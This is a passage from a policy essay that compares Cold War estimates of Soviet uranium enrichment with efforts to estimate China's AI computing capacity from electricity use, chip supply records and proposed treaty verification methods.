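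The Soviet case is closer to the Chinese one than a comparison of fourfold and 20-fold errors suggests. Because diffusion plants ran alongside centrifuges for decades, an estimate for all four Soviet sites would have been too low by a factor of only 1.8 in 1971 and about three for the whole period to 1987. An analyst of Chinese computing could make an error of that size by using a conversion factor a few years out of date.

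New chips can also take over much faster than centrifuges did. Centrifuges took from the early 1960s until 1971 to reach 45 percent of Soviet enrichment capacity. By March 2026, capacity added since September 2025 made up 44 percent of China's official computing total. Some of that growth may come from a change in what the ministry counts, but an average efficiency calculated one year could be out of date the next.

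More efficient chips would be easier to detect from power use than centrifuges were. In 1971 centrifuges did 45 percent of the enrichment work with about 3 percent of the electricity. Chips four times as efficient as the rest would need 17 percent of the electricity to do 45 percent of the computing. Doubling a site's output with such chips takes 25 percent more power, compared with 4 percent for machines that are 25 times as efficient. A 25 percent increase would have exceeded Reeves's 15 percent margin of error for Novouralsk. Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment have margins wider than 25 percent, so an increase of that size could go undetected at a single site.

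### Which way each mistake pushes

The table shows several mistakes an analyst could make about a Chinese site or, in one case, a whole country. It uses the efficiency figures given earlier for each chip.

| What the analyst assumes | What is really there | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200s and B300s | Huawei 910Cs | 2.1 to 2.5 times too high |
| Nvidia H100s | Nvidia H20s | 3 to 6 times too high |
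| Huawei 910Cs | Nvidia B200s and B300s | 2.1 to 2.5 times too low |
| Chips from three years ago | New chips, after gains of 1.6 times a year | 4 times too low |
| Huawei 950DTs doing 8-bit work | Huawei 950DTs doing 4-bit work | 2 times too low |
| Every rack full | 76 percent of racks full | 1.3 times too high |
| Average power use equals capacity | Average use is 60 to 80 percent of capacity | 1.3 to 1.7 times too low |
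| All data center power goes to AI | Less than 20 percent does | More than 5 times too high |

The factor in the last row has little to do with chips but causes one of the largest errors. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since, but an analyst who starts from a national figure for data center electricity still has to determine that share. The CIA's economic analysts had the same difficulty with aluminium smelters.

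Smuggled Nvidia chips would make an estimate too low if the analyst assumed that all the chips were Chinese. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million altogether.

Even that much smuggled computing distorts an estimate based on power surprisingly little. Suppose the other two-thirds are all 910Cs, and an analyst assumes that the smuggled chips are 910Cs too. The analyst's total would be about 9 percent too low if the smuggled chips are H100s, and 19 percent too low if they are B200s and B300s. With 1.6 million H100-equivalents of the newer chips, it would still be only about 31 percent too low. Smuggled chips draw power, so the analyst counts them but assumes too little computing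 per watt. Someone who added up only legal imports and Chinese production would miss them completely.

How to measure a low-precision chip depends on what the estimate is for. Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as an H100 in 8 bits, but about equal to one for a model that runs well in 4 bits, a format the H100 does not have. For such a model, the 8-bit figure would understate how many users a Chinese site could serve, though it might still be the better guide to training.

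The problem is worse for chips designed only for inference (running finished models). They can do far more inference per watt than a general-purpose chip, so a conversion to H100-equivalents may understate their inference capacity and overstate their training capacity. But Scher and Thiergart point out that engineers have used Amazon's Inferentia chips for training, so the distinction between inference and training chips isn't always firm.

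Empty racks make an estimate based on cooling equipment too high, while idle chips make one based on metered electricity too low. Even busy chips draw less power than their rating. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the actual power draw of an H100 and its share of the server at about 1 kilowatt, against a rating of 1.28 kilowatts. An analyst who divided a meter reading by the rating would miss more than a fifth of the chips.

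These errors can cancel out, as they might have in estimates of Soviet enrichment around 1970. An analyst who assumes a site matches Nvidia's efficiency, but doesn't know the site has doubled its 4-bit speed, could get the right answer for inference by accident and then repeat both mistakes in the next estimate.

### A surprise as large as the centrifuge

Chips already on sale differ enough in efficiency to make an estimate wrong by a factor of 20 or more. If Rubin's claimed gain applies to 8-bit work, an analyst who assumed a site held Nvidia's H20s when it held Rubin chips would underestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 30 to 40.

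But to make that mistake about China as a whole, the analyst would have to be wrong about hundreds of thousands of chips that a foreign company had made and sold. A closer counterpart to the centrifuge would be a Chinese chip that worked on a new principle and did 20 times as much computing per watt. China would also have to manufacture it in large numbers and install it in existing data centers without foreigners learning how well it worked. The Soviet Union managed something similar because it made centrifuges for its own closed plants and didn't need to market them. Huawei publishes the names, dates and intended performance of chips it has yet to build, because it wants developers to write software for them. A chip reserved for the state would need no advertising, so its performance could stay secret for longer.

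A surprise of this size is more likely in what AI developers can do with a given amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing required for a given level of AI capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The gain would reach 20-fold in 2.7 years from algorithms alone, or in just under two years if chips also improved by a factor of 1.6 each year. Parshall still uses the threefold figure for current progress.

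An analyst could therefore convert megawatts to H100-equivalents correctly and still be badly wrong about what China can train. The Soviet estimates had a similar second step, from kilograms of uranium to numbers of bombs, but analysts of AI face much faster change.

### Counting the chips

To check a conversion factor, analysts need evidence about the chips that doesn't come from electricity.

The number of chips depends mainly on the supply of silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wafers are the discs on which factories make many processors at once, and HBM is the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month and gets 30 good processors from each. It makes 3.6 million processors a year, enough for 1.8 million chips with two processors each. If each chip also needs eight stacks of HBM, and the company can get only 8 million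 stacks a year, it can finish no more than one million chips. Stockpiles can shift some of that output from one year to another, but only until they run out.

Few companies make these inputs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three firms produce HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Analysts could learn a great deal about foreign chips in China from these companies' records, but less about Huawei's chips, because foreign analysts have to estimate from outside what Chinese factories produce.

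Sales and customs records show who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, about 78 percent. Its search for data centers found the buildings that house only 15 percent of the chips. However, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the untraced chips only to China as a whole, so the records are weakest for the country in question. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that US rules require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but that enforcement has gaps.

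Purchases of other equipment can help too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring who buys the equipment needed to build and run data centers.

Engineers can take a chip apart to find the size of its processors and how much memory it has, and run standard tests on a working system to measure its speed and power draw. Together these give the conversion factor for that type of chip, but they don't show how many of the chips a country has or where they are. After Gernot Zippe's briefing on the Soviet centrifuge, Washington similarly knew about the machine but not how many were in use, and a count of the rotors leaving the factories would have been more useful.

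Inspectors inside a data center can see the type and number of chips and whether they are running. Foreign analysts would need China's consent to inspect Chinese data centers.

A chip count and a power figure are more useful together than separately. Suppose an analyst assumes that a site with 150 megawatts of IT power uses 910Cs, which need about 1.5 kilowatts each, and estimates 100,000 chips, or 76,000 H100-equivalents. Sales records then show that the site received 150,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would need 225 megawatts, more than the site has. Either a third of the chips are in storage or elsewhere, or each one uses only 1 kilowatt.

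Testing one of the chips can settle the question. If it draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, and computes as fast as a 910C, the site has 114,000 H100-equivalents and the first estimate was a third too low. If the sales records had listed only 60,000 chips, those chips would have accounted for 90 megawatts. The analyst would then have to explain the other 60 megawatts. Ordinary servers or chips missing from the records might be using that power, or the power estimate might be too high.

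This works only if the two figures are independent. Epoch AI used sales estimates to identify the chips at Horinger, so those estimates can't also confirm the identification.

Analysts could do a similar check for the whole country. The 2 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's smuggling report would need about 3.9 gigawatts of IT power if they were all 910Cs, and about 1.7 gigawatts if they were all B200s and B300s. If analysts could find only 2 gigawatts of AI load in China, they would have to conclude that the chip count was too high, that they had missed some sites, or that China had much more efficient chips than they thought.

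ChinaTalk estimates a higher total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its total includes computing that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services. Any of those servers that are abroad do not add to China's electricity use, so this comparison has to exclude them.

Supply counts are imprecise. If a count is as uncertain as ChinaTalk's, and the power figure is as uncertain as Epoch AI's for a single site, the combined error is a factor of about two in either direction. The comparison would therefore not reveal a 50 percent error in the assumed efficiency, but it would probably reveal a fourfold error and almost certainly reveal a 20-fold one.

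### How much verification proposals rely on power

Several groups have proposed ways to check that countries keep to an agreement on AI, and most treat power monitoring as one of many tools. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals. Five include monitoring electricity use to find hidden data centers, and seven include a registry of chip locations.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips because the same amount of computing needs less power each year. A group of 5,000 H100s already draws only about 6 megawatts, which they think is too little to reveal a secret site. They believe searching for data centers might work above 50,000 chips, but they would not make it the main part of a verification system.

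Scher and Thiergart see a use for power figures at sites that a country has declared. Inspectors would work out how much electricity the declared chips should draw, compare that with the actual draw, and look for undeclared chips if the two differed. They acknowledge that this is difficult where a site mixes older chips with newer, more efficient ones. For example, 10,000 H100s draw about 13 megawatts. If B200s and B300s used half of that power and H100s the other half, the total draw would be the same, but the site would have the computing power of about 12,600 H100s.

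*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting power meters inside declared data centers. Operators would report what their chips had been doing, and inspectors would check that the reported work added up to the total the chips could have done, which they would estimate partly from the meters. This is one of six largely independent layers of verification. Others include security features in the chips and protection for whistleblowers, and satellite images are only a supplement. The inspectors would know which chips they were measuring, but Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a given AI task should use on given equipment as an unsolved problem.

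*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would require any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would use power monitoring, supply records, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers to help find existing chips.

Parshall relies on electricity much more than the others, and asks whether a grid operator could find a group of as few as 16 H100s. With cooling, they would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households use. Power companies have found hidden loads of that size. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared the power entering local lines with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by over 80 percent.

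Parshall allows for more efficient chips by recalculating the load for Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 systems, which lowers it to about 15 kilowatts. That is a modest change, but if performance per watt kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the load would be under 4 kilowatts three years later. The method would need a new threshold for each generation of chips. It also can't directly detect chips that share a meter with a larger customer, so Parshall expects inspectors to visit many sites, about 30,000 a year in the United States in a number of scenarios. He leaves out power generated off the grid. A foreign government could apply the method to China only if China shared its grid data.

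*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a US–Chinese agreement that places nearly all AI chips in data centers each side can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would find existing chips. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power stations produce. Customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would lead to the rest. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that these methods could locate 98.5 percent of chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare. In this plan, electricity use helps to find the large sites, but the chip count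 comes from records and inspections.

Without an agreement, governments would have to rely more on what they can observe from outside. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. Satellite images would be part of that. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with what their owners had announced, and found inconsistencies in both. Analysts can use images to correct a company's claims about construction, but they still have to choose the conversion factor themselves.

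Scher and Thiergart warn that electrical power becomes a poorer guide to compute as chips improve. Centrifuges created the same problem for estimates of Soviet uranium enrichment. They don't mention that case in arguing against relying on power, and neither does Parshall in converting chips to kilowatts. Baker and colleagues cite the Cold War in their introduction, but as evidence that rival states can cooperate on arms control.
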